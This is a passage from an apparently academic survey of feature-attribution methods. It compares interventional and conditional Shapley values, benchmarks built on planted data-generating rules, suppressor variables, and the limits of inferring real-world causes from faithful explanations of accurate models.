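where μᵢ is the feature's average. This is exactly how much the output falls when the feature is set to its average, so the test measures what interventional values are defined to be. It is still a useful demonstration of how conditional values can mislead an applicant. For an applicant to our lender with a debt of 1.2 and a postcode index of 1, the conditional values are 0.486 for debt and 0.414 for postcode. Debt ranks first, but setting it to the average does not change the prediction at all, while setting postcode to the average lowers it by 0.9.

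The biology case used the simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Chen and colleagues fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 causal genes up to each position in the list than the interventional ranking, and both did better than a random order.

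Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others, some of which may be causal. Conditional values recover some of these by sharing credit among correlated genes, including those the model does not use. Similarly, for the lender's model, which does not use debt, they give this true cause 0.405 instead of 0. But the best predictor already uses the right feature, and for that model the same sharing falsely suggests that postcode is a cause by giving it 0.45 instead of 0.

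Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Interventional values then recovered more causal genes than they had with Lasso, and the results were similar to those from conditional values with Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So if the goal is to learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the attribution method.

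### Arguments for interventional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and assumed feature independence as a shortcut for estimating them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should instead be defined with the marginal expectations that this shortcut produces.

They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the computer. These normally match, but a clerk could type in a different postcode without changing the applicant's debt or the value entered for it. To find the effect of the entries in S, we should therefore fix them and leave the other entries with their usual joint distribution, which gives the interventional v(S). The only causal assumption is that a program's inputs determine its output, so we don't need to know whether debt affects where people live.

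This reasoning holds for the lender's model. Typing in a different debt doesn't change the prediction, and typing in the average postcode index lowers it by 0.9, which matches the interventional values of 0 and 0.9. But the reasoning applies only to values typed into the model. If an applicant paid off a debt and then moved, the prediction would change, even though debt has an interventional value of zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, prefer the name "marginal" because "interventional" suggests a change in the real world.

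### Arguments for conditional values

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) start from the intended meaning of v(S), which is the model's output when we know only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows only that an applicant has a debt of 1 should guess that the lender's model will predict a loss of 0.81. The interventional guess is 0, which is too low for most such applicants. This is a good argument if v(S) represents what a person can infer about the prediction, but it doesn't address which inputs the model uses.

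Both sides also ran experiments, but these do not settle the matter because each side measured accuracy against its own preferred value. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the interventional value, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), as the correct attribution. Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional value as correct. In their simulation with a linear model and three Gaussian features, the version of SHAP that assumes independence did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Each group found its preferred version more accurate, which was inevitable if its estimates were reasonably good.

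Frye and colleagues object that interventional values depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, where training has not constrained it. This is not a problem in the lender's example, because a linear formula applies the same weights to every input, but it can matter a great deal for a neural network or a random forest.

To show this, they generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. A point's features were all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1, except in 1% of the points, where the first five features were readings of the opposite value. This made those points outliers. They trained an isolation forest, an outlier-detection algorithm, and it identified every outlier. They reasoned that a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. The interventional explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases with the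 least noise and in two-thirds with the most, while the conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional method had mixed features from different points, which created new outliers, and the forest's scores for these distorted the attributions.

Frye and colleagues call the interventional explanations "unambiguously incorrect". The explanations are incorrect about what made the points unusual, which is what most users of an outlier detector want to know. But the correct answer came from how the data were generated, and the forest's score can also depend on the other 15 features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conditional values agreed better with the structure of the data here, but weaker evidence that interventional values misdescribed the forest.

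### Credit for features the model never uses

The lender's model ignores debt, yet conditional values give debt 45% of the credit for the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider this a defect. They propose a condition called Dummy, under which a feature gets zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. To see whether violations occur in practice, they trained a Lasso model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven.

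This is consistent with the rule that a player who never adds anything gets nothing, because that rule applies to the game v, not to the model f. In the conditional calculation, debt adds 0.81 when it joins first, because it carries information about postcode. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn that discussions of Shapley values often confuse conditions on the game with conditions on the model.

Whether the credit is a defect depends on what the user wants to find out. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about a fairness check on a model that must not use a certain feature and doesn't use it. Conditional values could still give that feature a large attribution, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

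Chen and colleagues see an advantage in the same behaviour. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index considerable importance because it correlates with features the model uses. A similar result for a sensitive feature would alert a reviewer that a model depends on it indirectly.

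Frye and colleagues showed how interventional values can miss such a case. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network matched the original's predictions on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its conditional values were similar to the original's. A developer could therefore make a model appear not to depend on sex while hardly changing its predictions.

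The premise behind conditional values is that models that behave the same on the data should get the same explanation. Suppose debt (x₁) and postcode index (x₂) were perfectly correlated. A model that predicts x₁ and another that predicts x₂ would then agree on every applicant in the records. At (1, 1), conditional values would give 0.5 to each feature for both models, while interventional values would give (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The models' predictions would differ only for an applicant who broke the correlation, for example by paying off a debt without moving.

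Conditional values also do not show whether a model uses sex or something correlated with it, or whether the correlated feature is a legitimate reason for the prediction. In the lender's example, postcode has a conditional value of 0.45 even for the best predictor, which uses only debt. Interventional values are the right check on a rule that forbids using a feature as an input. Conditional values are more relevant to a rule about whether predictions carry information about that feature, and a reviewer could also compare the predictions for different groups.

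### Estimating the conditional distributions

Interventional values are easy to estimate because averaging the model's output over random records gives an unbiased estimate of v(S). Conditional values require the distribution of the unknown features for every group of known ones. Ten features form 1,024 groups and 30 form over a billion, although software usually samples only some of them.

There may be no records that match the known values, so the obvious method of averaging over them can fail. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which might match only the person whose prediction is being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that if every feature value is unique to the person, whichever feature is revealed first identifies their record and gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share. For the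 lender's applicant, each share would be 0.45, regardless of the model's formula. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the features produced equal shares.

Averaging over *similar* records avoids this problem but requires a cut-off for similarity, and the attributions changed when Sundararajan and Najmi changed the cut-off. Aas and colleagues gave closer records more weight. This worked well with up to about three known features, but with more it did worse than assuming a Gaussian distribution or a related form. Frye and colleagues trained neural networks to learn either the conditional distributions or v(S) itself. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that all these methods can be biased, and that the size of the bias is hard to measure because the true conditional expectations are unknown outside simple synthetic data.

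Strong correlation between features makes the estimates less reliable, and this is when the choice between the two versions matters most. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for a conditional measure of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. In simulations with 500 records and little or no correlation, the 95% intervals contained the correct value about as often as they should. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, as in the lender's example, the intervals for those features contained it only 73% and 68% of the time. This happened even though the method assumed the right form of distribution, and more data did not solve the problem.

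Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for a group of closely correlated features. For the lender's applicant, treating debt and postcode as one player gives v({1, 2}) − v(∅) = 0.9 under either definition. The two definitions then agree, but the combined value doesn't show which of the two features the model uses.

### Attempts at a compromise

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard and leaves interventional ones aside. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the interventional version dominates recent work and that the most common open-source software uses it. Gnasso considers the choice unsettled and treats the two as different quantities, neither of which is always preferable. The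 calculations for the lender's model support that view, since both sets of values are correct for what they measure.

Some proposals add causal knowledge. *Asymmetric* Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies them to gene data. Suppose high debt forces people to move to areas with a higher postcode index. Debt then comes first, so its conditional value for f is 0.81 − 0 = 0.81, and postcode gets the remaining 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. This sensibly describes how debt affects the prediction by changing where applicants live.

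Suppose instead that low pay causes both high debts and a high postcode index. Paying off a debt would then leave the postcode and the prediction unchanged, so debt should get an attribution of zero. The lender's records could look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know from another source which is true. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) attributes predictions by intervening on the arrows of a causal diagram, so it also needs the diagram in advance. Chen, Covert and colleagues think the lack of known causal diagrams makes such methods impractical for most applications.

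Chen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that rewriting the features as independent factors might remove the conflict, since the two versions agree when features are independent. For the lender, we can split the postcode index into the part that debt predicts, 0.9x₁, and an independent remainder, r = x₂ − 0.9x₁. The model becomes

f = 0.81x₁ + 0.9r.

At (1, 1) the remainder is 0.1, so both versions give 0.81 to debt and 0.09 to the remainder. But we could instead split debt into a part that postcode predicts and an independent remainder. The model would still be 0.9x₂, so both versions would give 0.9 to postcode and nothing to the remainder of debt. The attributions now depend on which factors the analyst chooses, rather than on the choice between interventional and conditional values.

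*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) keeps the original features and changes how the method averages over them. It considers the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated features, where the conditional value of the first feature includes the square of the second, a term that is not in the model. Replacing conditional expectations with an oblique projection accounts for the correlation and gives attributions that are arguably closer to the model's formula. This may better describe a model with correlated features, but it does not make the attributions describe the outcome.

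It is also unclear how much the choice helps people who use explanations at work. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation. But conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, compared with a statistically insignificant 11% for interventional values.

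A standard test that deletes the top-ranked features gave both versions an average score of 0.16, so it would not have helped a developer choose between them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also trained fast approximations of each version, as a company might for live transactions. The approximations agreed with the slower calculations on the most important feature 80% of the time for interventional values and 63% for conditional ones. An analyst who sees conditional values from such a system may therefore be more confident in a less accurate calculation.

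## Testing explanations against a known data-generating process

Chen and colleagues could count the causal genes in each ranking because they had written the simulated drug response themselves. Other researchers use the same idea to measure structure agreement. The basic test has four steps:

1. Write rules for how the features arise and how they determine the outcome, and generate records from those rules.
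2. Train a model on the records.
3. Run an explanation method on the model.
4. Compare the explanation with the rules.

An explanation can disagree with the known rules that generated the data because the explanation method misdescribed the model, the model never learned the rules, or the explanation and the rules describe different quantities. A single score does not show which cause is responsible.

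### Planted relations and human annotations

DFKI's catalogue of evaluation methods lists several ways to build a known relation between inputs and labels into a dataset. Some researchers compose images from simple shapes and label each image by the shapes it contains. Others join several pictures into a mosaic in which only one tile is relevant to the label, or calculate labels from a few columns of random numbers. Ideally, the rules leave only one valid reason for each label. If every triangle in a set of images is red, colour and shape both identify triangles, so neither is the only valid reason for the label.

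When researchers cannot build a known answer into the data, they can compare explanations with human annotations instead. For example, a radiologist might outline a tumour, and a program could check whether the pixel with the largest attribution falls inside the outline. DFKI's catalogue treats such tests as measures of *plausibility*, or agreement with what people expect, because a model can base its predictions on other evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. A person asked to mark the evidence for "horse" would outline the animal, so an explanation that correctly exposed the model's reliance on the watermark would get a low plausibility score.

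People can also be wrong about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may use a real pattern that no expert knows about, so an expert could reject a correct explanation. Annotations therefore cannot replace planted relations as a test of structure agreement.

### Business research and the loan simulation

Many researchers already treat explanations as evidence about data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 papers from the business literature that had used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 63 (42%) drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, and another 15% had ambiguous wording. One paper recommended SHAP with a machine-learning model as an alternative to ordinary regression. The 150 papers were not a random sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide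 to the field.

The conclusions were mostly about the direction of a feature's effect, the order of importance, or which few features mattered most. Ragodos and colleagues defined a measure for each:

- *Directionality* is the share of cases in which a feature's attribution has the same sign as its true effect. A feature with almost no effect passes if its attribution is less than 1% of the largest one.
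- *Concordance* is the rank correlation between the attributions and the true effects.
- *Relevance* is the share of the k features with the largest true effects that are also among the k largest attributions.

One study simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and decided approvals by a weighted sum of those features, so the true effect of each was known. Credit score had the largest weight, and sex had zero weight. A neural network trained on these records predicted approvals with 86% accuracy. For 100 test applicants, SHAP did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance, two of the three measures, and LIME did better than SHAP on all three.

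They then generated 100 more datasets, each with 3 to 100 independent features and a noiseless linear rule. The models were 82% to 99% accurate, but with more than 20 features, SHAP's average directionality was generally below 0.5 and LIME's was close to 0.5.

### Slopes and contributions

Most of SHAP's failure in these results follows from its formula for a linear model with independent features, in which an attribution is the slope times the feature's distance from its average. If the slope is 2 and an applicant is 1.5 units below average, the attribution is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The positive slope and the negative attribution are both correct, because the slope is the change in output for each extra unit of the feature, while the attribution is how far this applicant's value moves the prediction from the average prediction.

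One of the simulated applicants, John, had no late payments, compared with an average of about 12. SHAP gave this feature a large positive attribution, which sensibly reflects that his clean record helped. The directionality test counts the attribution as an error because late payments reduce the chance of approval.

A feature with a symmetric distribution is below its average half the time, so even perfect SHAP values for a perfect linear model would have the opposite sign to the feature's slope in half of all cases. A correct explanation should therefore score about 0.5 on directionality. For the same reason, ranking features by attribution can give a different order than ranking them by slope. If one feature has a slope of 2 and another a slope of 1, an applicant who is 0.1 units above average on the first and 1 unit above on the second gets attributions of 0.2 and 1.

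Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, argue that comparing SHAP values with regression coefficients is inappropriate. They used models whose structure made each feature's contribution known and converted every explanation into contributions before scoring it. On four real datasets, SHAP's average cosine distance from the correct contributions was at most 0.003 for six of seven models and 0.049 for the seventh, an image network. Zero means the explanation's contributions are in exactly the same proportions as the correct ones. LIME's distances ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

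SHAP did clearly better than LIME in this study and clearly worse in the loan simulation. The choice of reference probably explains much of this difference, since LIME reports slopes and SHAP reports contributions. Ragodos and colleagues are still right about the papers they criticise, because reading a negative SHAP value as evidence of a negative relation is a mistake even if the value describes the model perfectly.

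However, the formula does not explain every error. John's attribution for marriage should have been positive, because he was married and marriage slightly increased the chance of approval. It was negative, so either the network or the SHAP calculation was wrong. LIME's results in the larger experiment are also harder to explain this way, because its weights are supposed to be slopes.

Ragodos and colleagues tried several remedies:

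- **Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average.** For the example above, −3 / −1.5 = 2, the correct slope. In the loan data, average concordance rose from near 0 to about 0.6, but directionality fell for marriage and for having a cosigner.
- **Giving LIME more samples and a much wider neighbourhood.** They prove that LIME recovers the slopes of a linear function as the number of samples grows, provided it does not first sort numerical features into bins. Averaging 100 runs of LIME also helped.
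- **Explaining a simpler model.** A network with two hidden units was almost as accurate as one with 100, and its explanations matched the true effects better on several measures.
- **Averaging explanations of ten networks.** This improved LIME's results but made no significant difference to SHAP's.

The first two remedies suit the linear rules in the simulations, but dividing by the distance from the mean can give the wrong slope for a nonlinear one. Suppose a model computes x², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 2, the SHAP value is 4 − 1 = 3. Dividing by the distance from the mean, which is 2, gives 1.5, but the slope there is 4. Division also magnifies small errors near the mean. If x is 0.01 units above the mean, an error of 0.05 in the attribution becomes an error of 5 in the estimated slope.

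A combination of remedies also improved results on real home-loan records from Boston. The reference there was the coefficients of a published logistic regression, which are estimates rather than a known truth. A network that had found a real nonlinear effect missed by the regression would have been penalised for it. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that no remedy makes the explanations reliable evidence about data, and recommend using them to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test.

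### Suppressor variables

Converting slopes to contributions does not settle which features *should* get credit. Suppose a model has to predict y from two features,

x₁ = y + d  and  x₂ = d,

where y and d are independent, normally distributed, and have mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect model is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals y. It needs x₂ to remove the disturbance d from x₁, but x₂ alone is unrelated to y. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*.

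Take a case with y = −1 and d = 3, so that x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and the prediction is −1. The interventional Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. For the conditional values, the best guess from x₁ alone is 2/2 = 1, and the best guess from x₂ alone is 0, which gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(−1 − 0) = 0

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(−1 − 1) = −1.

The conditional definition gives all the credit to x₂, the feature unrelated to the outcome. Looking only at the top-ranked feature does not help either, because x₂ ranks first under both definitions. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the output of several popular methods for a two-feature problem and makes the same point about rankings.

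Haufe and colleagues argue that explanation methods should not mark suppressors as important. They propose a requirement called the *statistical association property*, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature is statistically related to the outcome. They reason that people use explanations to check models, make discoveries and choose interventions, and that each use assumes this property.

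A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to adjust the reading. A scientist who saw a large attribution for age might then look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease. Similarly, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using it to remove differences between men and women from another feature. An auditor could mistake this correction for discrimination.

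Deletion tests do not detect the problem. In the example above, replacing x₂ with its average raises the model's squared error from 0 to 1, and retraining without x₂ raises it to 0.5. An explanation therefore scores better on both tests if it gives x₂ a large attribution.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the outcome, and reports that many popular methods did poorly by this standard. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the approach to image problems that a linear model cannot solve. Its images show tetrominoes, the shapes from Tetris, on backgrounds of random noise, correlated noise or real photographs. The correct explanation is the location of the shapes, and the choice of background controls whether suppressors are present.

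### What a suppressor tells the model

The obvious reply is that x₂ *is* informative about y once x₁ is known. An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, makes this concrete. A doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and C is independent of Y.

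Suppose the reading is 125. For a patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, this is the expected reading without diabetes, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of diabetes below 0.01%. For a patient who ate 20 grams, the expected reading is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, and the probability of diabetes is about 96%. A doctor should therefore consider what the patient ate when interpreting the reading. Eating more carbohydrate does not protect against diabetes, though its negative Shapley values might suggest that it does.

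Haufe and colleagues accept that the best model needs the suppressor but question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If d changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ both change and the prediction stays the same, but if a clerk types in a different x₂ without changing x₁, the prediction changes. An attribution of zero for x₂ would fit the first case but not the second, so a method that always gave suppressors zero would fail a basic test of model-level fidelity.

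The requirement also has a problem with features that work only in combination. Suppose a hallway light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If people set the switches at random, the position of one switch alone doesn't help predict whether the light is on, although the two positions together determine it. The statistical association property would forbid giving importance to either switch, even though nothing else controls the light.

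Martin and Haufe agree that examining features one at a time is not enough. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures what a feature adds when an intervention *sets* the other features to certain values, whereas ordinary conditional values measure what it adds when the others are *observed* at those values. Setting the glucose reading by intervention breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate adds nothing and gets zero credit. Setting one light switch leaves its effect on the light intact, so the other switch still gets credit.

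cc-Shapley needs a causal diagram and assumes that no hidden variable affects two or more of the variables in the diagram. It also does not measure causal effects. For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), it would still assign 0.45 to postcode, because it includes the plain association between postcode and losses.

"Important in the data" can therefore mean at least three things, and they disagree even for simple examples:

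| Feature and outcome | Related to the outcome on its own | Informative once the other features are known | A cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate and diabetes | No | Yes | No |
| Glucose reading and diabetes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One switch and the hallway light | No | Yes | Yes |
| Debt and loan losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode and loan losses | Yes | No | No |

A benchmark's designer has to choose one of these columns as the correct answer. The first suits a search for new predictors, the second suits a decision about which measurements to keep collecting, and only the third suits a choice of intervention. A method that scores badly against one column may still work well for another of these purposes.

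### When the model does not use the planted relation

Even with a clear definition of importance, comparing an explanation with the data-generating process doesn't check how the model reasons. Carmichael and Scheirer object that there is "no guarantee" that a black-box model follows the reasoning planted in the data, even if it performs well. Yet according to DFKI's catalogue, the central assumption of these tests is that a model that predicts accurately uses the intended reasons.

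The assumption fails in the lender's example, where the planted relation is that debt produces losses but the model uses only postcode. The benchmark would therefore give the highest possible score to an explanation that wrongly attributes the model's predictions to debt, and the lowest to a faithful one that attributes them to postcode.

Requiring an accurate model does not solve this. If the correlation between debt and postcode were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the best model that uses only postcode would have a squared error of 0.25 + (1 − 0.99²) = 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the best possible model. Its R² against losses would be 0.78 instead of 0.80, even though it ignores debt. The catalogue repeats a recommendation to score only predictions that are correct and confident. This filter removes some obvious failures, but this model's predictions for most applicants would pass it.

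The benchmark in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) is especially open to the objection. It uses generated tables with 10,000 records and 48 features. Different rules label different groups of records, and the benchmark stores the features that determined each label. An explanation's score depends on how many of these features it finds, how many others it includes and whether it ranks them correctly.

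Moustafa trained a standard model on each of about 4,000 such datasets and chose 11 that covered the range of model performance from worst to best. The final score gives more weight to the more complex datasets. But a model that predicts badly probably has not learned the rules, so the score depends most on the datasets where the planted answer is least likely to describe the model.

Correlated features also make a low score harder to interpret. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on XAI-Bench, a collection of synthetic datasets, and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Correlation can make an explainer less accurate, but it also gives the model more ways to predict well without using the planted relation.

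The objection matters to anyone grading explainers, but much less to the business researchers whom Ragodos and colleagues criticise. Those researchers' conclusions depend on the whole chain from data to model to explanation, so they are wrong if the model has learned the wrong relation, even if the explainer describes the model perfectly. In the loan simulation, explanations matched the true effects better as the network became more accurate, so part of the original mismatch probably came from the network.

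### Separating the model from the explainer

A researcher who wrote the data-generating rules can run the explainer on the planted function as well as on the trained model. For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), the interventional values for debt and postcode are 1 and 0 on the planted function, and 0 and 0.9 on the trained model. Both pairs are exactly right for the function being explained, so the whole mismatch comes from the model. If the explainer had failed on the planted function, the model could not have been the cause, because that test does not involve it.

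Carmichael and Scheirer tested explainers against models whose workings are known instead of against the data, as did Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) in *Through the looking glass*. These tests measure model-level fidelity, so they cannot replace a test of structure agreement, but they can rule out the explainer as the cause of a low score on such a test.

Independent features give a stronger guarantee. Let m be the planted function and f the trained model. The model's *avoidable* error, E(f − m)², is the part of its squared error that does not come from noise. With independent features, the mean squared difference between the interventional Shapley values of f and m for any feature is at most this avoidable error. This is because both functions split into uncorrelated parts, one for each feature or combination of features, and a Shapley value adds up some of those parts with weights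 no greater than 1.

For example, if the avoidable error is 0.02, the attributions for a feature differ by about 0.14 or less on average (the square root of 0.02). This bound does not hold when features are correlated. If debt and postcode have a correlation of 0.99, the postcode model also has an avoidable error of 0.02, but the mean squared difference between its attributions for debt and the correct ones is 1. Independent features are therefore the fairest test of an explainer, but they exclude suppressors and proxies such as postcode, which cause most of the problems in real data.

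Researchers can also keep realistic data and check separately what the model learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the data. In the "confounded" version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the "balanced" version, half of each had one, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. Each score below is the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

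| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data performed much worse when the watermark was no longer informative, so they had clearly learned to use it. The networks trained on balanced data performed about equally well on every version. An attribution method that reflects what a network has learned should therefore assign the watermark much more importance in the first group than in the second.

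Five popular methods failed to do so. They gave the watermarked area high importance in all three groups of networks, including the group trained without watermarks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The attributions also looked similar to the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

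Some of the importance attributed to the watermark may be legitimate. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark must have affected their outputs. The networks trained on balanced data may have used the watermark as a suppressor to recover the parts of the picture underneath. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, so their measure could not detect whether a method correctly showed the watermark pushing a prediction towards "dog".

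But these points do not explain why the attributions barely changed when the networks' reliance on the watermark changed so much. The methods also gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. This resembles the loan simulation, where an attribution depended on how far a value was from the average as well as on its slope. The tests in the table had already established which networks relied on the watermark, so the small difference in attributions between the groups is evidence against the attribution methods.

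## Whether a faithful explanation of an accurate model tells us about the world

When researchers use machine learning to study a disease or a market, they have no written rules to compare an explanation with, because those rules are what they want to discover. Many rely instead on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model predicts the outcome well.
2. The explanation is faithful to the model.
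3. Therefore, the explanation describes how the outcome comes about.

The business papers that treated SHAP values as findings about data had to assume, whether or not they said so, something like the argument that a faithful explanation of an accurate model also describes the world. That argument is clearly unsafe when the explanation is only roughly faithful and the model only roughly accurate, since Eshbaugh's linear surrogate agreed closely with an accurate network and still predicted insurance costs worse than ordinary regression did. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what follows when the explanation is fully faithful and the model fully accurate.

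### Two levels of one inquiry

People usually don't say what an explanation should be faithful to, a problem Watson calls "ambiguous fidelity". He treats the model and the process that generated the data as different levels of abstraction, neither of which is the correct target in general. When a patient named Jack asks about his diagnosis, his question has no definite answer until we know its context, level of abstraction and purpose. If Jack suspects that the model used his race, he is asking about the model. If his doctor trusts the diagnosis and thinks the model has found an unknown marker of the disease, the doctor is asking about Jack's body.

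Causal questions are much easier to answer about the model than about the world. If the model is fixed, always gives the same output for the same input and is open to queries, an analyst can change one input value, hold the rest constant and rerun it. No hidden cause can interfere, so the analyst directly observes what the model would have done. Nobody can do this with a patient, who cannot both take a treatment and not take it.

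If lowering the entry for Jack's heart rate changes the model's diagnosis, that entry is a cause of the model's output. But heart rate may only be a proxy for some unmeasured process that produces the disease, in which case a drug that slowed Jack's heart would not cure him. Watson points out that this can happen even if the model's predictions are always right.

Watson recommends interventional attributions for auditing a model and conditional ones for learning about the system, where he thinks they are needed to find "the right causal structure". Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, object that conditional methods reveal only associations unless the researcher makes further assumptions. The lender's example supports their objection, since conditional values credit postcode even for the best predictor. Watson also tells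 researchers to build a causal model of the system, so he does not expect attributions to be enough on their own. But then the causal model is what justifies a causal conclusion.

### Why better scores do not close the gap

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, by Nick Oh and Helen Jin, rejects the argument even when both premises hold perfectly. According to its footer, the paper appears in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

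Researchers check the first premise by comparing predictions with outcomes, and the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check uses the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Two models could therefore pass both checks equally well even if only one had the right structure, and no one could tell which from any combination of the scores. Oh and Jin develop this argument through three cases, each with broader agreement between the model and the phenomenon than the one before.

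**A confound that fails at new hospitals.** DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied neural networks that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed a network representative of those in dozens of studies, varied it slightly to produce hundreds of models, and classified thousands of X-rays. The networks predicted well on held-out images from the original sources but lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

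Saliency maps, which show an attribution for each part of an image, highlighted some regions with no sign of disease. These included the image edges and the laterality markers that show which side of the body is which. To check whether the networks used the markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis.

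The maps were faithful, and an auditor would have found them very useful. But they highlighted a marker in the same way as a cloudy area of lung. The researchers could tell that the marker was spurious because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Whether a dataset contains such shortcuts can depend on how it was assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative cases. Each could in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither could in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

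A confound could hold everywhere that researchers can test. Oh and Jin's example is how a patient is positioned for an X-ray. In the COVID-19 study, part of this positioning had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both datasets. If that relationship were perfect in every hospital researchers could reach, a network that used positioning would make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, and no test on collected images could distinguish them. Adding a hospital would help only if the relationship failed there.

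One sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, because their predictions would differ. By assumption, no such patient turns up, so researchers have to create the case. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the positioning, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that the two scores do not provide.

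This problem depends heavily on the perfect relationship between positioning and disease. If the two disagreed in only 1% of patients, 10,000 records would contain about 100 cases that could show whether a network relied on positioning. But researchers would have to suspect positioning before they looked for those cases, and the network that used it would be only about one percentage point less accurate. In practice, a confound can therefore go undetected in testing even when the data contain the evidence needed to find it.

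A model can match a phenomenon on every input without working the way the phenomenon does. For example, a hallway light might be on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If a and b stand for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, one model could compute |a − b| and another a + b − 2ab. Both give the right answer for all four settings, but neither calculation resembles the wiring, where current flows only if the two switches connect to the same wire. A faithful explanation of either model would therefore be wrong about how the light works.

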